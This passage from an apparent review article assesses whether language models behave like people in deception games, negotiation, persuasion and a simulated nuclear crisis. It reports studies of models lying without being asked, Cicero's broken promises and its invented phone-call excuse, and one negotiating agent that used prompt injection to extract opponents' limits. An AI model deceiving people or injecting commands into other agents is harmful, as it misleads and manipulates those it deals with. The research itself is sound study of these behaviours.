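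They therefore built GRAIL, a hybrid agent in which a separate probability model does these calculations. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 recorded games from two Avalon websites, estimates how suspicious each player's votes and quest results are. The probability model combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are Evil. A language model processes the discussion and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL then supports a quest only if it rates each member as more likely to be Good than Evil.

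In the experiment, 44 people played in groups of three, without knowing that any of the other players were programs. In each group, two played as Evil and one joined three agents on the Good team. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games, and teams with OpenAI's o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL also judged proposed quest teams better than the human Good players did.

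Rahimirad and colleagues also ran 20 games for each pairing of Good and Evil agents, so human liars can be compared with models in the same role. ReCon is an earlier agent that prompts a language model, here GPT-4.1, several times per turn.

| Evil players | Evil wins against GRAIL (%) | Evil wins against o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReCon | 55 | 95 |
| People | 33 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 75 |
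| o4-mini | 10 | 50 |

DeepSeek-R1 won at almost the same rate as the human liars, but GRAIL's estimates of who was Evil suggest that it is a poorer substitute for them than the win rates imply. In games against models, these estimates usually became confident as the game went on. They still distinguished the two sides in games against people but never became as confident, and the discussion changed them more than it did in games between models.

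Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception than the models. They may be right about hiding one's identity, but ReCon won more often than people did. The human players were also novices, who may be hard to read simply because they play erratically. The teams differed too, since the people playing as Evil faced one human opponent and the three agents. GRAIL played only as Good, so its success is evidence that a program can catch human liars, but not that it can imitate them.

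Invented lies may still be useful for training a detector. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 250 Avalon games in which language models wrote most of the dialogue, following assigned tactics such as half-truths and reverse accusations. They used the games to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On new games of the same kind, the best trained version matched Claude Opus 5.5 at identifying the Evil players. On 20 games between people, all the trained versions did better than the untrained one. The scripted lies must therefore have something in common with human lies, or at least with the way Avalon players react to them. But because the researchers chose the tactics, the dialogue can't be used to estimate how often people use each one.

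### Lying without being asked

Werewolf and Avalon assign some players the job of lying, and early research on deception by language models often did something similar. Keller and Eisenmann's review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that Hagendorff first published in 2023. The experiments used short scenarios, such as a burglar asking where to find something valuable, and larger models like GPT-4 could choose a deceptive answer. This showed that the models could work out how to mislead someone, but not whether they would do it on their own.

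Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested eight models from 2024 or earlier for spontaneous deception. The main game was matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same option and the other wins if they choose differently. The model chose first, in secret, and then sent the other player a message in its own words. The instructions did not mention lying. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the option the model had not chosen.

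Lying made less sense in two other versions of the game. In one, all the payoffs were zero, and in the other, the opponent chose before the model wrote its message. A third version kept the original rules but added a reminder that lying is morally wrong. The table shows how often five of the models lied, out of 144 trials in each condition.

| Model | Original game (%) | No payoffs (%) | Opponent chose first (%) | Moral reminder (%) |
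|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 22 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 28 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49 | 22 | 17 | 40 |

These models lied much more when a lie could help them. The other three, including GPT-3.5, lied in at most 5 percent of trials in the original game. Taylor and Bergen suggest that weaker models may not detect when a lie would help them.

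Even so, most of the models lied too little to play the game well. An opponent can always win by believing a player who always tells the truth, or by assuming the opposite of what a player who always lies says. A message naming an option reveals nothing only if such messages are false half the time. Llama 3 70B lied at about that rate, but probably not for strategic reasons, since it also lied in 22 percent of trials when it had nothing to gain. The other models may have been closer to half than the table suggests, because messages that named neither option counted as honest.

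The models also lied in a cooperative game. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both take a risky option, but the safe option protects a player whose partner backs out. In 164 trials across all eight models, a model announced the risky option and then chose the safe one. The reverse happened only 8 times. People might well do the same, but Taylor and Bergen didn't test people, so their results can't show whether the models lied as often as people or for similar reasons.

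### When reasoning makes models more honest

In March 2026, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Think Before You Lie* that models lied less when they reasoned before answering. They gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and admitting the truth will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

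Without reasoning, the models favored honesty about 80 percent of the time, and somewhat less often when honesty had greater downsides. Reasoning made them more likely to choose honesty, and more reasoning generally had a larger effect. The effect appeared in six open models from three developers and in Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues contrast this result with earlier experiments by Capraro and colleagues, in which people were less honest when they could deliberate than when they were under time pressure.

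The arguments in the models' written reasoning didn't seem to be what made them choose honesty. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decisions from a set of reasoning texts and had Gemini 3 Flash guess them. It guessed correctly for 97 percent of the texts that led to honest choices but only 53 percent of those that led to deceptive ones. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding random noise to the model's internal activity also reversed deceptive choices far more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues propose that honesty is the more stable state for these models, so almost any extra processing tends to return them to it.

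If this holds in experiments on lying, turning on reasoning to make a simulated player more realistic could make it less so. But the comparison with people is indirect, because the human results come from different tasks and writing more sentences isn't the same as having more time. Yuan and colleagues also measured which option a model recommends in a moral dilemma, whereas in a game where lying is a legitimate move, reasoning may help a model identify lies that would win points.

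### Keeping track of who knows what

This seems to have happened in a game that Ackerman (2026) designed to test theory of mind through actions in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*. Two teams of two watch objects move between containers, and players miss whatever happens while they are out of the room. One player then has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns their team a point. Before that, the model can ask another player what is in a container, tell them what is in one, truthfully or not, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, while passing loses nothing.

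The best action depends on who has to answer and what they know. If a teammate has to answer and missed a change, telling them the truth loses half a point and earns one. If they already know, the model should pass. If an opponent has to answer and knows the truth, a lie that they believe loses half a point but denies their team a whole one. If the opponent is already mistaken, a lie loses half a point and gains nothing.

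Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, along with ten people. When models had to act without writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent ones matched people at tracking what others knew or believed, but none did notably better than chance at recognizing that they might have missed something and should ask. With written reasoning, several recent models matched people on this task too.

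When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the models' average score on the self-knowledge task rose from 53 to 92 percent, so they understood the rules. When he simply asked them questions about the original stories, they were right about a teammate's knowledge 95 percent of the time but about their own only 62 percent of the time. They evidently had trouble treating themselves as a player who, like any other, can miss things.

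The human baseline shows only that people can do the tasks. Ackerman recruited the ten participants through online groups about AI alignment and suspects that they were more attentive and intelligent than average.

Models that wrote out their reasoning lied to opponents more often, and were much better at limiting their lies to situations where lying helped. Even when given a list of what each player knew, models without written reasoning chose correctly between lying and passing only 29 percent of the time on average, although the margin of error is very wide. A researcher who wants a simulated player to deceive strategically may therefore need to let it reason first, although reasoning had the opposite effect in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas.

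### Does honesty training make models poor simulated liars?

The newest models in Ackerman's study, from Anthropic's 4.6, OpenAI's 5.4 and Google's 3.1 series, lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests this may be because developers have tried to shape the models' character. If so, training a model to be more trustworthy could also make it worse at simulating people who lie.

The moral reminder in Taylor and Bergen's experiment makes this plausible, because it shows how easily honesty can override strategic incentives in a model's choices. The one-sentence reminder cut GPT-4 Turbo's lies from 16 percent of trials to none. The effect was much smaller for Llama 3 70B, which Taylor and Bergen suspect is due to differences in training. But the experiment tested the effect of a prompt, and neither study compared the same model before and after honesty training.

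Models trained to be honest still bluff at poker and deceive other players in Werewolf, where the rules make lying part of the game. Any distortion from this training is probably greatest where lying is optional and most people would consider it wrong, as when a participant breaks a promise or overstates a result for money. Social scientists often want to study such lies. A model that won't tell one when simulating a player might still predict that a person would.

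A direct test would give the same opportunity to lie to people and to two versions of a model, one with honesty training and one without. Shapira and colleagues' comparison of base and helpful models has the right structure, but it covers people's decisions to trust, not to lie.

A die-roll task would suit this purpose. Each participant rolls a die in private and earns more by reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but honest players should report a six about 17 percent of the time. If 40 percent report a six and nobody who rolled one hides it, the share L of the other players who falsely claimed one follows from

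1/6 + (5/6)L = 0.40, or L = 28 percent.

A good simulated population would contain about that share of liars, but one produced by a model that always reports its roll truthfully would contain none. The task is harder to set up for a model because the researcher usually has to put the roll in the prompt. Unlike a person with a die under a cup, the model then has good reason to assume that someone already knows the answer.

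## Negotiation, persuasion and crisis bargaining

In the ultimatum game, one of the simplest forms of bargaining, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. The responder can accept the split or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. In experiments, proposers offer about 40 percent on average, and responders often refuse offers below 20 percent. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

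Even a selfish proposer therefore has to predict the responder. If a(x) is the probability that the responder accepts a share x, the proposer's average earnings, as a fraction of the whole sum, are

(1 − x)·a(x).

Suppose 60 percent of responders would accept a tenth of the sum and 80 percent would accept a fifth. Offering a tenth earns the proposer 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent of the sum on average, while offering a fifth earns 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent. If the sum is so large that hardly anyone would refuse a tenth of it, the smaller offer earns more.

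*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested whether models respond to stakes as people do. It replicated an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran with 916 people in villages in northeast India, using sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sums grew, proposers in the villages offered smaller shares and responders refused less often.

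Ten models made offers for the same sums and for 200,000 rupees. They also played the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse. A proposer who worries about refusal should therefore give no more in that game than in the ultimatum game.

| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer (%) | Offers more when the other player can refuse? | Offers as stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | – | Fall |
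| GPT-5.1 | 45 | Yes | No steady trend |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | Yes | No steady trend |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | No | No steady trend |
| GPT-4o | 34 | No | No steady trend |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | Yes, except at the highest stake | No steady trend |
| GPT-4 | 23 | No | No steady trend |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20 | Yes | No steady trend |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6 | No | No steady trend |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Yes | Flat above 20 rupees |
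| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | No | Fall |

No model matched both the size of people's offers and how they changed as the stakes rose. Claude Opus 4.1's average offer was almost the same as people's, but its offers went up and down. Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily but were about a tenth the size of people's.

The human average of 19 percent is unusually low, probably in part because the instructions explain at length why a proposer should offer the minimum. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received nearly the same instructions but offered at least twice as much, which is about the textbook figure of 40 percent for people in ordinary ultimatum games. A researcher who compared the models only with that figure would have found them humanlike.

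The models may have been drawing on published results. In one example of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that proposers in many experiments offer 30 to 40 percent, but its most common offer was one rupee.

Details that should matter little also changed the models' offers. All the prompts told the models to answer as if they were human, and repeating this instruction at the end raised the offers of seven models. Telling them that they already owned 493 rupees lowered the offers of nine, some only slightly, whereas prior earnings made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. Polachek and colleagues tested the models only as proposers, so their results don't show whether a model would reject a very low offer.

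### Simulated negotiators beside real ones

Few studies compare simulated negotiators with transcripts of people in the same negotiation, and those that do mostly use small or old models.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. Each model played both buyer and seller 100 times. The human transcripts came from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit.

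To describe how each side's offers moved, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve,

offer = d + b·tanh(ax − c),

where x is the round, d is the middle of the curve, b is half the distance the negotiator is willing to move, a is how suddenly the movement happens and c sets when it happens.

| Negotiators | Median price ($) | Middle of buyers' curve ($) | Middle of sellers' curve ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
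| People | 230,000 | 230,500 | 229,500 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 228,500 | 225,000 | 227,500 |
| o4-mini | 226,300 | 225,000 | 226,500 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 225,000 | 225,000 | 228,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225,000 | 225,000 | 227,000 |

People typically split the difference, while two of the models typically settled at the lowest price the seller could accept. Shah and colleagues treat the last two columns as first offers, but that can hardly be right for people, because human buyers would then have opened with a higher price than human sellers. The columns better indicate the range in which each side bargained, and model buyers clearly bargained in a lower range than human buyers.

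The prompt may be part of the reason. The buyer instructions that Shah and colleagues published, which are for later versions of the game, give the buyer a target of $225,000, so a model that kept offering this amount may have been following instructions. Those instructions don't explain why the model sellers gave in, or why several revealed their lowest price early, against their own instructions.

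People also timed their concessions differently from models. They tended to hold firm, concede in a short burst and hold firm again. On a 0-to-1 index of this rigidity, human buyers scored 0.64. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.008 as a buyer because it conceded a little at a time throughout. Bargaining power also had little effect on how models negotiated. GPT-4.1 nano typically sold the house for $235,000 whether the seller was in no hurry or desperate.

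The difference in misstatements was small. o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 nano 5 percent and people 3 percent. Asking questions and listening made up 30 percent of people's tactics but less than 5 percent of any model's. GPT-4.1 initially labeled the tactics, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

A model can resemble people in one respect but not another. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, used 248 disputes that people had role-played over a jersey a buyer ordered for a sick nephew. Four models each acted out 250 disputes, with personalities and priorities chosen to match the human participants'. Kwon and colleagues classified what each side said as an appeal to interests, rights or power, among other categories.

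By this measure, a dispute simulated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from a human one about as much as two human disputes differed from each other. But Claude's characters were the angriest, with an anger score of about 0.65 compared with 0.29 for people. GPT-4.1's characters came closest to people's anger, at about 0.47. People's anger also varied more from one dispute to the next than that of any model's characters. Claude's characters almost never walked away from a dispute, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's characters walked away from 53 percent of theirs.

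The comparison with the most recent models is *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026). In it, 23 pairs of business students negotiated a job offer with several terms, and both sides could gain by conceding on the terms they cared about less. Each side's gain is the value of the deal minus the value of walking away. The students' combined gains averaged 87 percent of the highest possible total.

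Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96 percent, significantly more than the students, so using them in place of people would underestimate how much value people fail to find. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75 percent, both significantly less than the students. GPT-5.2 (92 percent) and Grok 3 (85 percent) did not differ significantly from the students, but with only 20 negotiations per model, this is weak evidence of a match.

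The weaker models improved when the researchers added steps for tracking the other side's preferences and planning each round, and none then did significantly worse than the students. Tracking preferences evidently helped the models find trades, although the planning may have helped too.

The rates at which these models reached agreement with each other are weak evidence about models in general, because most of the 13 had to pass a screening test that required them to reach a deal when an acceptable one existed and walk away when none did. When students negotiated against model agents, about 92 percent of the sessions ended in a deal. In judgments based on the transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro lied at a rate of about 40 percent, GPT-5.2 at 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 32 percent, while xAI's models had much lower rates. These figures aren't comparable to the 3 percent for people in the house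 sale, because that figure counted only one kind of lie.

### A competition between agents

An agent that bargains well with other agents may be using tactics that would fail with people. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a GPT-4o mini buyer that offered $350, received a counteroffer of $375 and then lowered its offer. People usually raise their offer at that point, and a human seller might well have ended the conversation. The seller in this case was another model, and the two reached a deal.

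The same caution applies to the largest study of negotiating agents, an MIT-led competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Participants from more than 50 countries, 253 in all, wrote instructions for the agents. Every agent faced every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental and a job. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions and chance.

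Warm agents, whose instructions emphasized friendliness and empathy, reached more deals than colder agents but earned less from each one. Closing more deals can outweigh earning less per deal, and warm agents did earn more overall in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made but created less value for the two sides combined.

These results fit established advice for human negotiators, but the agent that claimed the most value used a method with no human equivalent. It used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made the opposing model reveal what it would offer. It then rejected anything worse by asking "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from a popular negotiation book. Its opponents' ratings of how the negotiation felt placed it in the bottom 4 percent.

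The competition's overall winner worked out its own goals, limits and likely counterarguments before the negotiation started. It closed 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for value created, value claimed and the impression it left. Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents. People's ratings of the experience correlated moderately with the agents' ratings (0.54), which suggests that the models rate rudeness and warmth somewhat as people do. The competition shows which strategies work between copies of GPT-4o mini, but it included no negotiations between two people for comparison.

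### Cicero and human play in Diplomacy

Cicero, an earlier system that Meta introduced in 2022, had a prediction of human behavior built into it. It played the game Diplomacy online with people and beat human experts. In Diplomacy, seven players try to conquer a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so nothing forces anyone to keep a promise.

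Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program. Meta's researchers trained one part of the system on records of human games to predict each player's orders from the board and the conversation. The planner then adjusted these predictions on the assumption that players look for good moves but don't stray far from what people usually do. If people choose move a with probability τ(a) and its expected value is u(a), the adjusted probability is proportional to

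τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ).

As λ gets smaller, the prediction moves away from ordinary human play and toward the action worth the most points. Suppose people in some position attack 10 percent of the time and defend 90 percent, but attacking is worth 2 points more. The predicted chance of an attack is 15 percent with λ at 4, 45 percent with λ at 1, and 86 percent with λ at 0.5.

Cicero chose its own moves in a similar way, giving up some theoretical strength to stay close to human play. It needed allies, and people find it hard to cooperate with a player whose moves they don't understand. The language model then wrote messages to fit the moves Cicero planned.

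Meta's researchers tried to make Cicero honest and said that it would never intentionally backstab an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, found several cases in the game transcripts that contradict this claim. In one, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise.

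Cicero's messages were supposed to match its current plans. A promise could still become false if the plan changed later, and some of the betrayals that Park and colleagues describe might have happened that way. But Cicero had already planned against England when it made the promise. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

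These examples were selected, so they show that Cicero deceived people but not how often, or whether it lied more than the people it played against. They also show that a system that learns from human conversations and searches for winning moves can mislead people even if no one trained it to lie.

General-purpose language models negotiate differently from human Diplomacy players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) placed models in 1,000 negotiations sampled from human games and compared the tactics in their messages with those of the original players. Every model differed substantially from the humans, and the closest was Magistral, an open model with 24 billion parameters.

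### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

Slater and colleagues told the player how to influence each character in their experiment, in which GPT-5 created false beliefs by moving people and objects. In conversation, a persuader often has to find out first what the other person knows and wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced *MindGames*, a persuasion game that tests this directly.

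The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety and the speed of AI development, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only some. Two particular facts would make the target switch to the persuader's proposal, but other facts would make it prefer a different one, so telling it everything fails.

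The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one condition and had to ask in the other. People beat the 2024 model o1-preview by 11 percentage points when the persuader had to ask, but the model did better than people when the persuader could see this information.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In their first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when new facts justified it. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers assigned them, and in the third, people acted on their own values. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

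| Target | What the target knows and values | Human persuaders (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29 | 6 |
| Program | Visible | 22 | 65 |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34 | 51 |
| People with assigned values | Visible | 35 | 66 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37 | 43 |
| People with their own values | Visible | 54 | 94 |

Against the program with a hidden mind, o3 did no better than if it had revealed facts at random. Two of the nine facts are needed and two are harmful, so the chance of success after n random disclosures is

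(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

Multiplying the chance of avoiding both harmful facts by the chance of then including both useful ones gives at most 7.5 percent, at six disclosures. On average, o3 made 5.3 disclosures per game and asked 4.7 questions about what the target knew or wanted. People disclosed less (2.5) and asked more questions (6.1).

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind, the use of theory of mind to plan how to change someone's behavior. They acknowledge that o3 could also have failed because it had trouble planning over several steps or dealing with such an unhelpful partner. o3 could usually choose the right facts when the target's mind was visible, so its difficulty was in getting that information when it was hidden. Models in Ackerman's game had similar trouble recognizing that they should ask.

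o3 no longer had this problem when its targets were people. In the second experiment, it asked only 0.4 questions per game when the target's mental state was hidden, yet it succeeded half the time. People often volunteered what they wanted, for example by asking which option was best for the environment. They were also willing to choose the persuader's favorite when it suited them as well as their own first choice, whereas the program stuck to its first choice.

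Moore and colleagues checked how the program would have responded to the same conversations. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded people 51 percent of the time and human persuaders did so 34 percent of the time, but either would have persuaded the program only 2 percent of the time. So human persuaders, like o3, seem to have relied on something other than a careful choice of facts when talking to other people.

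The experiments with human targets are much smaller than the first experiment. Moore and colleagues had to exclude many games in which the target's first choice didn't fit their values, and the 94 percent comes from only 18 games. o3's lead over people was statistically significant when the target's mental state was revealed but not when it was hidden. The safest conclusion is that o3 persuaded people at least about as well as other people did, despite failing the test that required it to infer a hidden mental state.

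### Out-persuading experts

A larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models and people could change real political opinions. Both argued for positions on British policy in text conversations lasting about 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

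| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |
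| Models | Prompt to provide information | 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. During coaching, they talked to the model that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they made 54 percent more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

Message length and speed help explain the models' lead. The models normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. Under these limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

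Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor, and the people being persuaded could hardly tell which partners made false claims. The link between claims and persuasiveness is only a correlation, and the limit on speed and length also changed things other than the number of claims. Still, the correlation and the effect of the limit both suggest that the models were more persuasive because they supplied more material.

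Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than human canvassers in an experiment where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the model increased donations by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser increased them by 6.6 pence.

The effects of persuasion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

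### Does success with people require an accurate model of them?

A persuader who makes enough claims doesn't need to know which one will work. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of changing a particular person's mind, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46 percent with 12 claims and 85 percent with 37. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for their results. They also mention that every claim may add a little, or that people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

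Human persuaders also reported taking a more personal approach in 71 percent of their conversations, relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. They were no more persuasive in these conversations than in the rest.

The models may still have good general information about what convinces people in Britain on a topic such as immigration, even if they infer nothing about the person they are talking to. Neither study measured this, because neither asked the models to predict how much an argument would change someone's view.

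Accurate information about the individual may still help. When people acted on their own values, o3's success rate rose from 43 to 94 percent if it could see their survey answers and what they knew. However, this difference was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games.

Understanding the other side accurately probably matters most when the other side doesn't volunteer accurate information. The program in the first *MindGames* experiment volunteered nothing, and o3 failed. A responder in the ultimatum game can't explain beforehand which offers they would refuse. A rival in a conflict has reasons to mislead, and a persuader who has done well with friendly strangers may have no relevant experience. Success at persuasion is therefore weak evidence that a language model can predict what a particular opponent will do.

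### A nuclear crisis between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options described in words, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score that the models didn't see. Returning to the original positions scored 0, using tactical nuclear weapons 450, and all-out war 1,000. The forecast errors in the table are average distances on this scale in games without a deadline.

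| Model | Actions that matched the announcement (%) | Forecast error | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75 | 85 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75 | 97 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 149 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. Once the conflict reached the nuclear level, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Players in the simulation chose an announcement and an action separately, which encouraged mismatches, so this is weaker evidence of a tendency to deceive than the unprompted lies in Taylor and Bergen's matching game. But a player who wanted to build trust and then exploit it would follow the same pattern of honesty followed by deception.

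Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate, but their average error of 85 points is hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last action. The forecasts were also least accurate when they mattered most. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals came to predict restraint, but it escalated suddenly when it faced defeat at a deadline.

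In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 threatened a serious escalation on turn 18 and then did much less. On turn 19 it announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, wrongly assuming that GPT-5.2 would not carry out this threat because it had not carried out earlier ones. GPT-5.2's last announcement was true, although Payne presents the episode as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation.

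The deadline had probably changed GPT-5.2's incentives, so its past behavior was a poor basis for predicting its next move. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

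*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports that no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and that after one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The simulation had no human players, so we can't tell whether this behavior is peculiar to the models or whether the game encourages it in anyone. Human leaders are a poor comparison. None has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but they face real deaths, and people playing the same game for points might also escalate more than they would in office.

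Payne describes an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that did include people. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are now old, but having experts play one side of Payne's game and make the same forecasts would show whether current models still differ from people and whether people would have predicted GPT-5.2's attack.

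## When simulated players can supplement human subjects

Simulated players can be useful in research even if they resemble people only loosely. Researchers can use them to pilot an experiment, to find hypotheses to test, to sharpen an estimate that also uses human data, or to replace human participants. Each use needs stronger evidence than the one before because it leaves fewer human choices that could reveal the model's mistakes, from a full experiment's worth after a pilot to none when the model replaces the participants.

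### Pilots and hypotheses

A pilot with simulated players costs very little and may reveal that the instructions are unclear. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, for example, both Claude models misread the rule for the bonus. A researcher who saw this in a pilot could reword the rule before paying anyone to play. If the rule confused only the models, the researcher would have spent almost nothing on the extra check. A pilot without problems is less informative, since a model may understand instructions that would confuse people.

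Researchers also use pilots to decide how many people to recruit, and models can mislead them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses two comparisons, covering 156 and 70 experiments, in which models overestimated the size of effects on average. Suppose a rule change really raises cooperation from 50 to 55 percent, but simulated players cooperate 60 percent of the time after the change. An experiment needs about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect, but about 1,570 per group for a 5-point effect. A researcher who recruited 390 per group would miss the real effect about 70 percent of the time.

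Using models to generate hypotheses is riskier, because people only play the experiments selected from the model's answers. In the larger of the two comparisons, by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects in the original studies. They also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. If 10 of 100 candidate hypotheses are true, a model with both rates would flag about 8 true ones and 75 false ones. Only about 10 percent of the flagged hypotheses would be true, the same as in a random selection. This is a pessimistic case, since both rates are the highest that Cui and colleagues found, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

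In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Jessica Hullman suggests having a model invent data that challenge a planned design, which doesn't require the model to behave like people. For instance, a 5-percentage-point rise in cooperation could mean that everyone became slightly more willing to cooperate, or that one person in 20 switched from never cooperating to always cooperating. An experiment in which each person plays once can't distinguish the two, and it is better to notice this before recruiting anyone.

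### Correcting a model with human data

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for combining many predictions with a smaller number of real observations. Suppose researchers have questionnaires from 10,400 people and pay 400 of them, chosen at random, to play a prisoner's dilemma. A model predicts from each questionnaire whether that person will cooperate.

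The model predicts that 60 percent of the 10,000 people who don't play would cooperate. For the 400 who do play, it predicts 58 percent, but only 48 percent cooperate. It was therefore 10 points too high where the researchers could check it, and they subtract those 10 points from its prediction for everyone else:

60 − (58 − 48) = 50 percent.

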